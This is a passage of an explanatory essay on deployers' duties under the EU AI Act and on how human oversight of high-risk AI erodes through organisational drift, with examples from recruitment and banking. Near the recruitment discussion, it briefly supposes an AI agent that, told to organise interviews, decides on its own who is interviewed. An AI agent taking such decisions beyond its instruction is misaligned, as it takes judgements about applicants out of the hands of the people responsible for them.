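# Deployer obligations under the EU AI Act and the gradual erosion of human oversight

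## The duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, and how oversight erodes

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns the companies that build AI systems, but a smaller part concerns the organisations that use them, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital that uses a surgical robot. These organisations must put competent people in charge of overseeing the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs. An inspector can easily verify that a bank appointed someone to oversee a system, but it is harder to establish whether that person is still watching it three years later. Research on industrial and military accidents gives reasons to expect oversight to weaken over time.

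### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

An organisation's duties under the Act depend on its role. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definitions as they have stood since July 2026. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, the recruitment firm that licenses the tool is a deployer, and somebody who plans a holiday with a chatbot is neither. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a hospital that builds a triage model and runs it on its wards under its own name is both provider and deployer.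 A deployer outside the Union also falls under the Act if people inside the Union use the system's output.

Nearly all the deployer duties concern high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk by two routes. One is to have a use listed in Annex III. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples: software that sorts CVs, software that scores exams, and credit scoring that can lead to a citizen being refused a loan. This route depends on the use, so the method that ranks CVs carries no such duties when a shop sorts its wine list with it. A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk classification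 if it poses no significant risk and the provider documents that assessment.

A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. This applies if the system is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI (the "2026 amendment"), narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude components that serve only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

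The 2026 amendment also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply and none of the deployer duties do. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, but it has to carry over only the technical requirements for systems and some provider duties, not Article 26, the main article on deployers. A factory that relies on AI to stop a press before it crushes a hand will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign anyone to oversee the system, though workplace-safety law may require it.

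### The duties and their dates

Most rows of the table below summarise *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's help desk for the Act. Article 4 is broader than the others because it covers all kinds of AI systems.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 4 | Deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff |
| Article 26(1) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Use the system in accordance with the instructions for use |
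| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Article 26(4) | Deployers that control the input data | Keep that data relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor operation, report risks and serious incidents, suspend use where a risk appears |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers that control the logs | Keep automatic logs for at least six months |
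| Article 26(7) | Employers | Inform workers and their representatives before use at the workplace |
| Article 26(8) | Public authorities | Comply with registration and refuse unregistered systems |
| Article 26(9) | Deployers that owe a data protection impact assessment | Use the provider's information in that assessment |
| Article 26(10) | Law enforcement | Obtain authorisation for biometric searches of recorded material and report on them yearly |
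| Article 26(11) | Deployers of Annex III systems that help decide about people | Inform the people concerned |
| Article 26(12) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Cooperate with the authorities |
| Article 27 | Certain deployers | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use |

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, though the 2026 amendment softened it. The duties in Articles 26 and 27 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Many older systems are exempt from these duties. Lawmakers postponed both dates, which were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

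The European Union explained the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the amending law. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, as were common specifications and official guidance. Member states were also slow to set up their national authorities and the systems for assessing products. Lawmakers judged that the benefit of keeping the old date did not justify the added cost of compliance.

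These reasons fit providers better than deployers. A bank can appoint a competent reviewer of credit decisions without a European standard. But it also needs the provider's instructions for use, because much of Article 26 refers to them, and a provider without a standard to follow may write poor ones. Delaying both sets of duties therefore makes some sense. White & Case advise businesses that the extra time does not materially reduce the work. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26.

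As of December 2026, the literacy duty is the only one in the table that applies. Nobody can yet study how human oversight changes after several years of compliance with Article 26. For now, evidence about how the duties will hold up has to come from deployments under other rules, from experiments, and from older work on how organisations lose control of hazardous technology.

### How careful work loosens

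Drift of oversight is the gradual weakening of human checking through many small changes in practice, none of which looks like a decision to stop checking. For example, a loan officer who used to read the whole file starts to read only the summary, and later reads only the files that the system flags. The manager sees the queue clear faster and gives the officer more files. The idea comes from safety science, where four writers have described different versions of it.

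Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, which began with control systems for hazardous plants and, after comparisons with accident records, moved on to operators, planners, managers and finally regulators. Rasmussen pictures work as movement inside a space with three edges, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work no longer functions safely. No instruction settles every step, so people have a good deal of freedom to try small variations, which Rasmussen likens to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Management pushes for lower cost and staff find the ways of working that take least effort, and together these pressures move the work towards the safety edge.

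A well-designed system has several defences, so that one lapse does no harm. Rasmussen argues that this contributes to the problem, because when a person breaches one defence and the others hold, nothing visible happens and nobody learns that the defence has gone. Under steady cost pressure, such defences are likely to decay one by one. One of his cases is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in charge of cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking had each been saving money or time in their own department, and none of them could see how the savings added up.

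A human reviewer is a defence against an AI system's errors. If the system is right 49 times in 50, a reviewer who stops reading the files and accepts its answers will be wrong in about one case in 50, and may never learn of the mistake.

Rasmussen was doubtful about the usual remedies. People tend to adapt to a wider safety margin until they have used it up, as happened with radar and anti-lock brakes. Campaigns for a "safety culture" work only while someone keeps up the pressure. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the edge of safe operation visible to the people who work near it, which requires measurement: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Rasmussen also described a shift in regulation from detailed prescriptions to general objectives, with companies choosing the method, and reported public concern that such rules are hard to enforce. Article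 26 largely follows that pattern, since it requires competent overseers but leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Standards can drift even when there are regular reviews, as they did in the space shuttle programme. Challenger broke apart in 1986 after the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed. Engineers and managers had met evidence of trouble many times and had each time come to regard it as acceptable, a process that Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls the normalization of deviance. She rejects the explanation that managers broke the rules or hid the danger. Each time a sign of danger appeared, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, reviewers compared the new evidence with what had been accepted at the previous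 one instead of with the original standard. Between 1977 and 1986 the accepted condition of the joints went from conservative to very risky, and NASA did not realise that its standard had moved.

NASA had some grounds for each acceptance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added a heat-resistant putty as a further sealant, and the shuttle kept coming back. When engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Vaughan later found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia, where the anomaly was foam debris. In both cases the decline took years, and NASA passed up many chances to intervene. This is a problem for a law on oversight, because a deployer that reviews its human checks every year against the previous year's practice can approve every step of their decline.

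NASA recorded what it had come to accept, but in the case Snook examined in *Friendly Fire* (2000), practice changed while the written rules stayed the same. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, concludes that everybody involved behaved much as theory would predict. He explains the shootdown partly by "practical drift", the gradual separation of practice from written procedure. People meet conditions that the procedure does not cover and find a workaround. Nothing bad happens, and with repetition the workaround becomes the normal way to do the job. An inspector who had read only the procedures would have seen little wrong.

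In *Drifting into failure*, Dekker (2013) restates five features of drift from a 2011 book. First, scarcity and competition create pressure. Second, drift happens in small steps, each of which makes sense to the person who takes it. Third, small differences in how a technology starts out can send it down very different paths. Fourth, the technology is unruly, meaning that its managers overestimate how far they control it. Fifth, the protective structure contributes to drift, because the boards, regulators, committees and procedures around an operation can make its workings more opaque, so that weak signals of trouble get lost.

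Dekker also explains why managers keep choosing the cheaper option in good faith. They can easily find out what a change saved, but what it "borrowed from safety" is much harder to quantify. From the evidence they have, the operation looks just as safe and more efficient. The chapter's main case is close to the situation of an AI reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies adopted the Gaussian copula, a formula that reduced the joint default risk of large pools of mortgages to a single correlation number, so they no longer needed to look at the loans themselves.

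These four theories were mostly developed by working backwards from disasters. They do not count the organisations that cut the same corners and came to no harm, or that noticed and tightened up again, so they cannot be used to estimate how fast checking decays. Dekker says that failure is not inevitable. The theories do offer a mechanism, which is plausible in a well-run bank because it does not depend on laziness or bad intent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues for applying such lessons to AI, and holds that AI systems are neither as novel nor as hard to assess as people suppose (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). It also observes that organisations undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their estimates of risk. Human checking also needs maintenance, so organisations may neglect it in the same way.

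The drift is probably worse with high-risk AI than with shuttles and ferries because the errors are less visible. A disaster exposes the drift publicly and ends it, but when a CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer never finds out.

### Drift of oversight and model drift

Engineers usually use "drift" to mean model drift, a change in an AI system's accuracy caused by changes in its data or surroundings. Oversight drift is a change in how people and organisations oversee the system. Both can do the same damage, as in the following example of a bank, which uses invented numbers.

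The bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month, and its scoring system makes a wrong recommendation on 40 of them. Loan officers review all 1,000 and correct 24 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 60%, so 16 wrong decisions go out to customers. If the economy changes and the system starts to make 80 errors a month, which is an example of model drift, officers who are as alert as before correct 48 and miss 32. If the system instead still makes 40 errors but the officers tire and correct only 8, they also miss 32.

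A dashboard that tracks the system's accuracy would show model drift but not a decline in the officers' oversight as they tire. The override rate would change in both cases. If officers never change a correct recommendation, it rises from 2.4% to 4.8% under model drift and falls to 0.8% when the officers tire. But a falling override rate could also mean that the system has improved and officers have less to correct. The catch rate is more informative but harder to obtain, because somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong.

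The two kinds of drift also compound each other. If the system makes 80 errors and the officers correct only a fifth of them, 64 wrong decisions go out. Because the officers have stopped looking for errors, they are also unlikely to notice that the system has deteriorated, even though they are best placed to do so.

Proposals for dealing with failure after deployment tend to focus on the AI system itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that most AI failures occur after deployment, when data shift, incentives change or somebody repurposes the system, and that the AI Act requires monitoring but has no enforcement mechanism for a system that degrades. The paper proposes a revocable certificate with a time limit and a defined scope of use. Its criticism of the Act is overstated for deployers, because Article 26(5) obliges them to suspend use of a system once they have reason to consider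 that it may present a risk, though this duty depends on somebody noticing the reason. A certificate tied to the system's behaviour would also have stayed valid in the bank with the tired officers, because the system there had not changed.

### Four questions for each duty

Rasmussen's remark that the pressure from safety campaigns works only while it lasts also applies to legal duties. If an organisation can discharge a duty once, before it switches the system on, that duty does nothing afterwards to counter the pull towards less cost and less effort. The duty in Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, whereas the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) continues for as long as the system is in use. Other duties are harder to classify as one-off or continuing. For example, "assign" in Article 26(2) might mean a single appointment or a standing obligation to keep a competent person in the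 post.

The bank example also raises the question of whether the duty covers only the machine or also the people overseeing it. A deployer can carefully monitor a system's accuracy, inputs and faults without learning whether its reviewers still catch errors.

A new review can start on a scheduled date, after an event that outsiders can see, such as a new version of the system, or when the deployer itself suspects that something is wrong. The last is the weakest protection against drift because it relies on the deployer to notice a problem, and an organisation that has stopped checking has few occasions to suspect one. The benchmark also matters. NASA had plenty of triggers for review, but each review started from the standard that the previous one had loosened.

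People outside an organisation can notice an erosion of oversight that people inside miss. Insiders compare this month with last month, so they miss small changes. A market surveillance authority, a works council or a rejected applicant can make a different comparison. Dekker's warning about protective structures still applies, however, because more reporting can also make warning signs harder to find. Reporting helps when it includes information that would change if reviewers stopped checking. An authority would learn much more about this from the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught than from training certificates.

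## Using the system as instructed, and what happens when the use changes

Article 26(1) is the deployer duty most closely related to Snook's practical drift, because it ties daily practice to a written document. Under the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure they follow the instructions for use. A technical measure might be a screen that locks the "reject" button until the recruiter has opened the CV. An organisational measure might be a written procedure, plus a supervisor who occasionally sits in on reviews.

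On paper, this duty is a good defence against drift. It lasts as long as the deployer uses the system, and it covers what people do as well as how the machine performs. It also has a fixed benchmark, which NASA's reviews lacked, because looser practice does not change the text of the instructions.

### What the instructions leave out

The weakness in requiring deployers to follow the instructions is that the provider writes them. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and a provider can describe oversight in a single sentence.

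The instructions for a hypothetical CV-screening tool state that a trained recruiter must review every recommendation before the firm rejects anyone. In the first month, each recruiter reviews 40 applications a day, at ten minutes each. Two years later, each reviews 200 in the same hours, at two minutes each. The firm is still following the instructions, because a trained recruiter still reviews every recommendation. Comparing practice with the written rules could have exposed the drift in Snook's case, but it would not do so here, because practice has become much looser without breaking any rule.

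Providers also have a commercial reason to keep the instructions vague. A firm buys a screening tool to save recruiters' time, and requiring ten minutes of review per application would remove much of that saving. Very detailed staffing instructions would also fit poorly with Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider indicates. The provider can therefore leave workload to the deployer, and the deployer can point out that the instructions do not mention it. The separate duty to give overseers the "necessary support" may fill some of this gap.

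Article 26(1) is still useful where the instructions are specific. If they limit a tool to applications in English and recruiters start feeding it machine-translated Polish ones, an inspector can establish a breach. A deployer concerned about drift could also ask the vendor for a tested review time before signing the contract, though Article 26 does not require this.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

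Some departures from the instructions change the deployer's legal role. Under Article 25(1), a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one, or if it makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk. It also counts as the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

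The new provider takes on all the obligations in Article 16. Among other things, it must run a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) and register it. The original provider is no longer treated as the system's provider, but it must give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

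Broadly, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose the assessment covered. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the original assessment.

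Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, or retrain it periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. It might also use the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Changing these settings doesn't alter the code or training data, but it can alter the risk to applicants. The classification depends largely on the scope of the provider's original assessment. Schnurr notes that this scope is a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who has to reassess the system later.

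All of these are changes to the system or its purpose. Article 25 does not apply if the retailer leaves the tool unchanged but halves the time recruiters spend on each application, although the shorter review could harm applicants more than new scoring weights would.

A system's behaviour can also change when its users have done nothing. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's model scores the risk to surgical patients, and another vendor's ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds. A routine update to the risk model makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores outside the range on which its vendor validated it, and it may perform worse. The update probably does not count as a substantial modification, because the risk model's vendor declared it in advance, and nobody has modified the alarm. A nurse who learned last year how far to trust the alarm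 may get no warning that its behaviour has changed.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Whether a new use makes a system high-risk depends partly on Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system even though its use appears in Annex III. The fullest account of the exemption is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

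- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, without materially changing that result.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before somebody assesses them.

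A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, documents its reasons and registers the system. The high-risk duties, including all of Article 26, then do not apply to the provider or any deployer.

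The draft contains many examples from recruitment, some of which lie close to the line.

| What the system does | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts | Outside Annex III | It does not recruit or select anybody |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Works out the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk | It can affect applicants' prospects |
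| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | It carries out the core of the evaluation |
| Gives applicants a risk score after a background check | High-risk | It profiles them and influences who advances |

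The European Commission gives human involvement little weight. A person's presence does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the use falls within Annex III. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A provider cannot exempt a ranking tool by requiring someone to approve the rankings. The Commission looks at the kind of output. General background information may be preparatory, but a recommendation on a particular case is not. In the background-check example, the Commission acknowledges that human review is formally part of the process but says the score still heavily influences who advances.

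Under the draft, a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk from the start, however carefully recruiters review its output. This approach is sensible if oversight tends to decay, because a classification that depended on recruiters' attention would become wrong as that attention faded.

The guidelines had not been finalised by early December 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), a compliance vendor's guide, says the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

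### From job adverts to rankings

Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose chatbot for all its staff, and its recruiters first use it to tidy job adverts. They write the requirements themselves and ask it for clearer wording. This is at most a narrow procedural task, and the firm's only duty from the table in the previous section is to support its staff's AI literacy. Then, one busy week, a recruiter types in only a job title and a sentence about the role, and asks the chatbot to supply the requirements. The recruiter would probably still describe this as help with an advert, but on the Commission's reading, a tool meant to supply job requirements would be high-risk, because the requirements help to determine who gets the job.

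Next the recruiters paste in CVs and ask for summaries. A summary that lists each applicant's jobs and degrees resembles the exempt CV database, but one that calls an applicant "a strong communicator with limited leadership experience" contains a judgement. The Commission classes competence profiles as high-risk when they affect who reaches the shortlist. A chatbot can produce either kind of summary from the same prompt. Schnurr considers a very similar case, in which HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand, and finds it unclear whether the firm becomes a provider.

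Then someone with 150 applications asks the chatbot which ten to read first. The chatbot is now ranking applicants. Annex III covers ranking, and the exemption is not available because ranking evaluates people individually. The use clearly becomes high-risk at this step, even though the firm did not buy any software or approve a project, and the change took only one more prompt.

The consequences for the firm depend on the chatbot company's documents. The general principles in another part of the European Commission draft treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the outset if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes such uses. If the chatbot company has failed to exclude recruitment properly, it is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the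 firm is a deployer with duties under Article 26. If it has excluded recruitment clearly and consistently, the firm may become the provider by changing the intended purpose. The chatbot company would then not have to give the firm any documentation, because it had specified that customers should not use the system for high-risk purposes.

A recruitment firm in that position would find it hard to meet the duties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with compliance and development teams at a bank, argues that companies building recruitment systems on another company's general-purpose model can struggle to get the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance, which also makes the systems harder for deployers to oversee. The study concerns companies that set out to build such a system, whereas recruiters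 who gradually began using a model to rank candidates would also start with no documentation of their own.

It is also uncertain whether a few recruiters' habits can "modify the intended purpose" of a product. Schnurr considers the case clear when a company builds a dedicated tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose system and returns a ranked shortlist, because the company has deliberately given the system a new purpose. With an assistant that all employees can use, the company may not have made any such decision. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, against the Act's aim of proportionate rules. (The paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells AI assistants.) A high threshold could let firms get the benefits of a ranking tool without anyone taking on the duties that go with it. The Commission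 is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Few people can notice the change. Each recruiter sees a small extension of what colleagues already do. The HR manager sees faster shortlists, and the IT department sees a licence it has already approved and perhaps a rise in use. The firm should tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but it can do so only if it knows. The market surveillance authority has no registration to examine. The firm could find out by sampling the recruiters' prompts every few months and checking whether they ask for judgements about people, but it has a reason not to look, because it might discover that it has become a provider.

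AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make even the recruiter's prompt unnecessary. An agent with access to the firm's email and calendar, told to "get the interviews organised", might choose the interviewees itself. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) fits such cases badly, because the purpose emerges from the system's behaviour without anyone choosing it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and separate human roles. The Commission's answer in the draft is to assess linked components and actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. This stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless, but the assessment still starts from what somebody intended.

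### When an exempt output becomes decisive

Oversight can also erode when a system that qualifies for the exemption stays the same but people use it differently. At first, recruiters may use the searchable CV database to find files, which they then read. Over time, they may start searching for "project management" and reading only the applications that come up. Extracting information from CVs is error-prone because, as Punzi and colleagues note, applicants use very different layouts and phrasing. If the software misses the project management experience in an unusual CV, no recruiter will see that application. The database was exempt because it had no material effect on selection, but it now determines which applications recruiters read.

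The Act does not clearly address this. The provider still intends the system for organising CVs, so its classification remains correct, and the deployer has not altered the software. One could argue that the firm has changed the intended purpose from filing to filtering, but it would be hard to say when. A market surveillance authority can re-examine an exempt system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but this provider did nothing wrong. Because the system is exempt, Article 26 does not require the firm to monitor it or assign anyone to oversee it, so the firm's growing reliance on it may go unnoticed.

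The Commission's narrow reading of the exemption limits the damage, because most outputs that people would be tempted to follow blindly, such as scores and recommendations, cannot qualify. The exemption can still cover factual checks, search results and neutral summaries. People can come to depend on these too, but such outputs do not recommend whom to hire.

### How the Court of Justice looked at reliance

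One test in EU data protection law depends more directly on what people do with an output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice considered whether a credit score could itself be such a decision.

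SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but the company gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because an agency that had made no decision would not have to explain its method and the bank would not know it.

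The AI Act classifies a system by what its provider intends, normally before anyone has used it. Under the SCHUFA test, the legal status of a score depends on how lenders use it, so it can change as they rely on the score more. If a bank's staff used to weigh the score against other evidence but now refuse everyone below a certain number, the score may fall within Article 22 of the GDPR even though the software hasn't changed. The GDPR already applies, while the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems do not yet.

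It is less certain that the SCHUFA ruling covers the recruitment case. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company produced and another used, whereas here a firm ranks applicants for its own recruiters, though a court might well ask the same question about reliance. The "draws strongly" test has no numerical threshold. Somebody also has to bring a case, and the woman in SCHUFA at least knew that she had been refused a loan and that a score existed. An applicant whose CV never came up in a search doesn't know how the firm chose or that software was involved. To show how strongly recruiters rely on an output, an applicant or an authority would need figures on how often recruiters depart from it, and Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to collect them.

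## Assigning human overseers, and how often they overrule the system

The Act's main safeguard against blind reliance is a person with the power to overrule the system. Article 26(2), in the text on the European Commission's help desk, requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons who "have the necessary competence, training and authority" and "the necessary support". The 2026 amendment left this sentence unchanged, and the Act doesn't define the sentence's main terms. Staff in several public services already have the power to overrule software but seldom use it, so the safeguard's effect depends largely on what Article 26(2) requires beyond appointing an overseer.

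### What the sentence asks for

To assign oversight to natural persons, a deployer has to give the task to particular people. A policy that "the credit team reviews all scores" probably falls short if reviewing isn't part of anyone's job. Using a second AI system to check the first would not satisfy the duty either.

Competence and training are separate requirements. A loan officer with twenty years' experience still has to learn how the scoring system fails, and an officer who has passed the vendor's course may be unable to tell a sound loan refusal from an unsound one.

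Authority is the power to depart from the system's output. An officer can hold that power formally but find it difficult to use. If accepting a score takes one click, while rejecting it takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, most officers will soon come to prefer accepting it. Article 26 does not require the two to take equal effort.

Support is the vaguest of these words and the most relevant to the gradual erosion of oversight. It could cover time per case, access to the full file, technical help, or a manager's backing when a colleague complains about delays. A firm can cut all of these without changing anyone's job description. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, which reproduces lawmakers' explanation of the deployer duties, lists competence, training and authority but omits support.

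Article 26(3) leaves a firm free to organise its own resources for the purpose of carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A firm that gives each reviewer five times as many files will cite this freedom. Given its purpose, the freedom covers how the firm supplies the necessary support, but probably doesn't let the firm withhold it. The same paragraph leaves other Union and national law in force, so any workload limits in labour law still apply.

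### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the article on human oversight as it has stood since July 2026, sets out what providers must do. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

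Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The left-hand column of this table follows that list, and the other two columns give examples of who would have to supply what.

| The overseer must be able to | The provider could supply | The deployer would have to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for different kinds of case | Time to study them |
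| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | A caseload that leaves room for doubt |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of each score | Access to the file behind the score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override button | Permission to use it without a penalty |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop button | Another way to get the work done meanwhile |

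According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the rule in the second row appears to be the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They argue that the Act makes the wrong party, the provider, responsible for addressing it, or at least only one of the right parties. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment and accountability for decisions, as well as to screen design. The provider mainly controls the screen and the instructions. Article 26 never mentions automation bias, even though it occurs in the deployer's offices.

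Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness rule as a duty to notify, which a line in the manual would satisfy. They propose reading the two articles together. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, they argue, the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should include whatever the deployer can do to keep its overseers aware of it. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet had to rule on it.

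For some products, Article 26 may apply in full even where Article 14 does not. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for Annex I systems that other product laws already regulate at least as strictly. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions it can limit. A hospital could therefore have to assign overseers under the AI Act to a surgical robot whose oversight features follow medical-device law.

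### One appointment or a standing duty

"Assign" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it is a single act: the deployer picks qualified people, records their names, and remains compliant until one of them leaves. The wording of Article 26 gives this reading some support, since it uses "monitor" and "keep" for duties that plainly continue. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, also describes a sequence in which the provider supplies the oversight tools and the deployer then assigns people to use them.

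On the broad reading, overseers must have the necessary competence and support whenever they oversee, so a lapse is a breach even if the appointment is unchanged. The text favours this reading. The sentence describes people who "have" certain things, which is most naturally judged while they are doing the work. Recital 91 says that overseers should have enough competence and authority to fulfil their tasks properly, and they fulfil those tasks over years. Article 14 refers to effective oversight during the whole period of use. Support is also hard to read as something a deployer provides only once. On the narrow reading, a bank could appoint a well-equipped reviewer, withdraw access to the customer files the next day, and still comply.

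Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that anyone trying to make people aware must also check whether they became aware, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard. If the same standard governs Article 26(2), a deployer has to care whether its oversight works now.

The broad reading would make Article 26(2) one of the Act's better defences against drift, but neither reading sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a required catch rate. (Article 14 comes closest to setting a number when it requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches.) In the previous section's example, recruiters' time per application fell from ten minutes to two. On the narrow reading, the firm has done nothing wrong. On the broad one, a market surveillance authority could argue that the recruiters no longer have the necessary support, but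 it would have to establish that two minutes is too little for this tool and these applications. The firm would reply that three minutes was fine last year. The standard for "necessary" support can loosen gradually in this way, as NASA's standard for an acceptable O-ring did.

In practice, inspectors may rely on paperwork whichever reading is right. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) points out that outsiders can see that a firm assigned and trained an overseer, but that neither fact is a good indicator of whether that person can still overrule the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that this ability declines when the system is good, because reviewers who see few errors get little practice spotting them. Bauer's examples include a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance were attributable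 to automation bias.

### How often staff overrule existing systems

Spain's VioGén is probably the best-known case. Police use it to judge how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to suffer it again. Officers enter her answers to a set of questions, and the software returns a risk level between no risk and extreme risk. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police make occasional, discreet checks on women with the lowest risk levels and give an alarm button to those with the highest.

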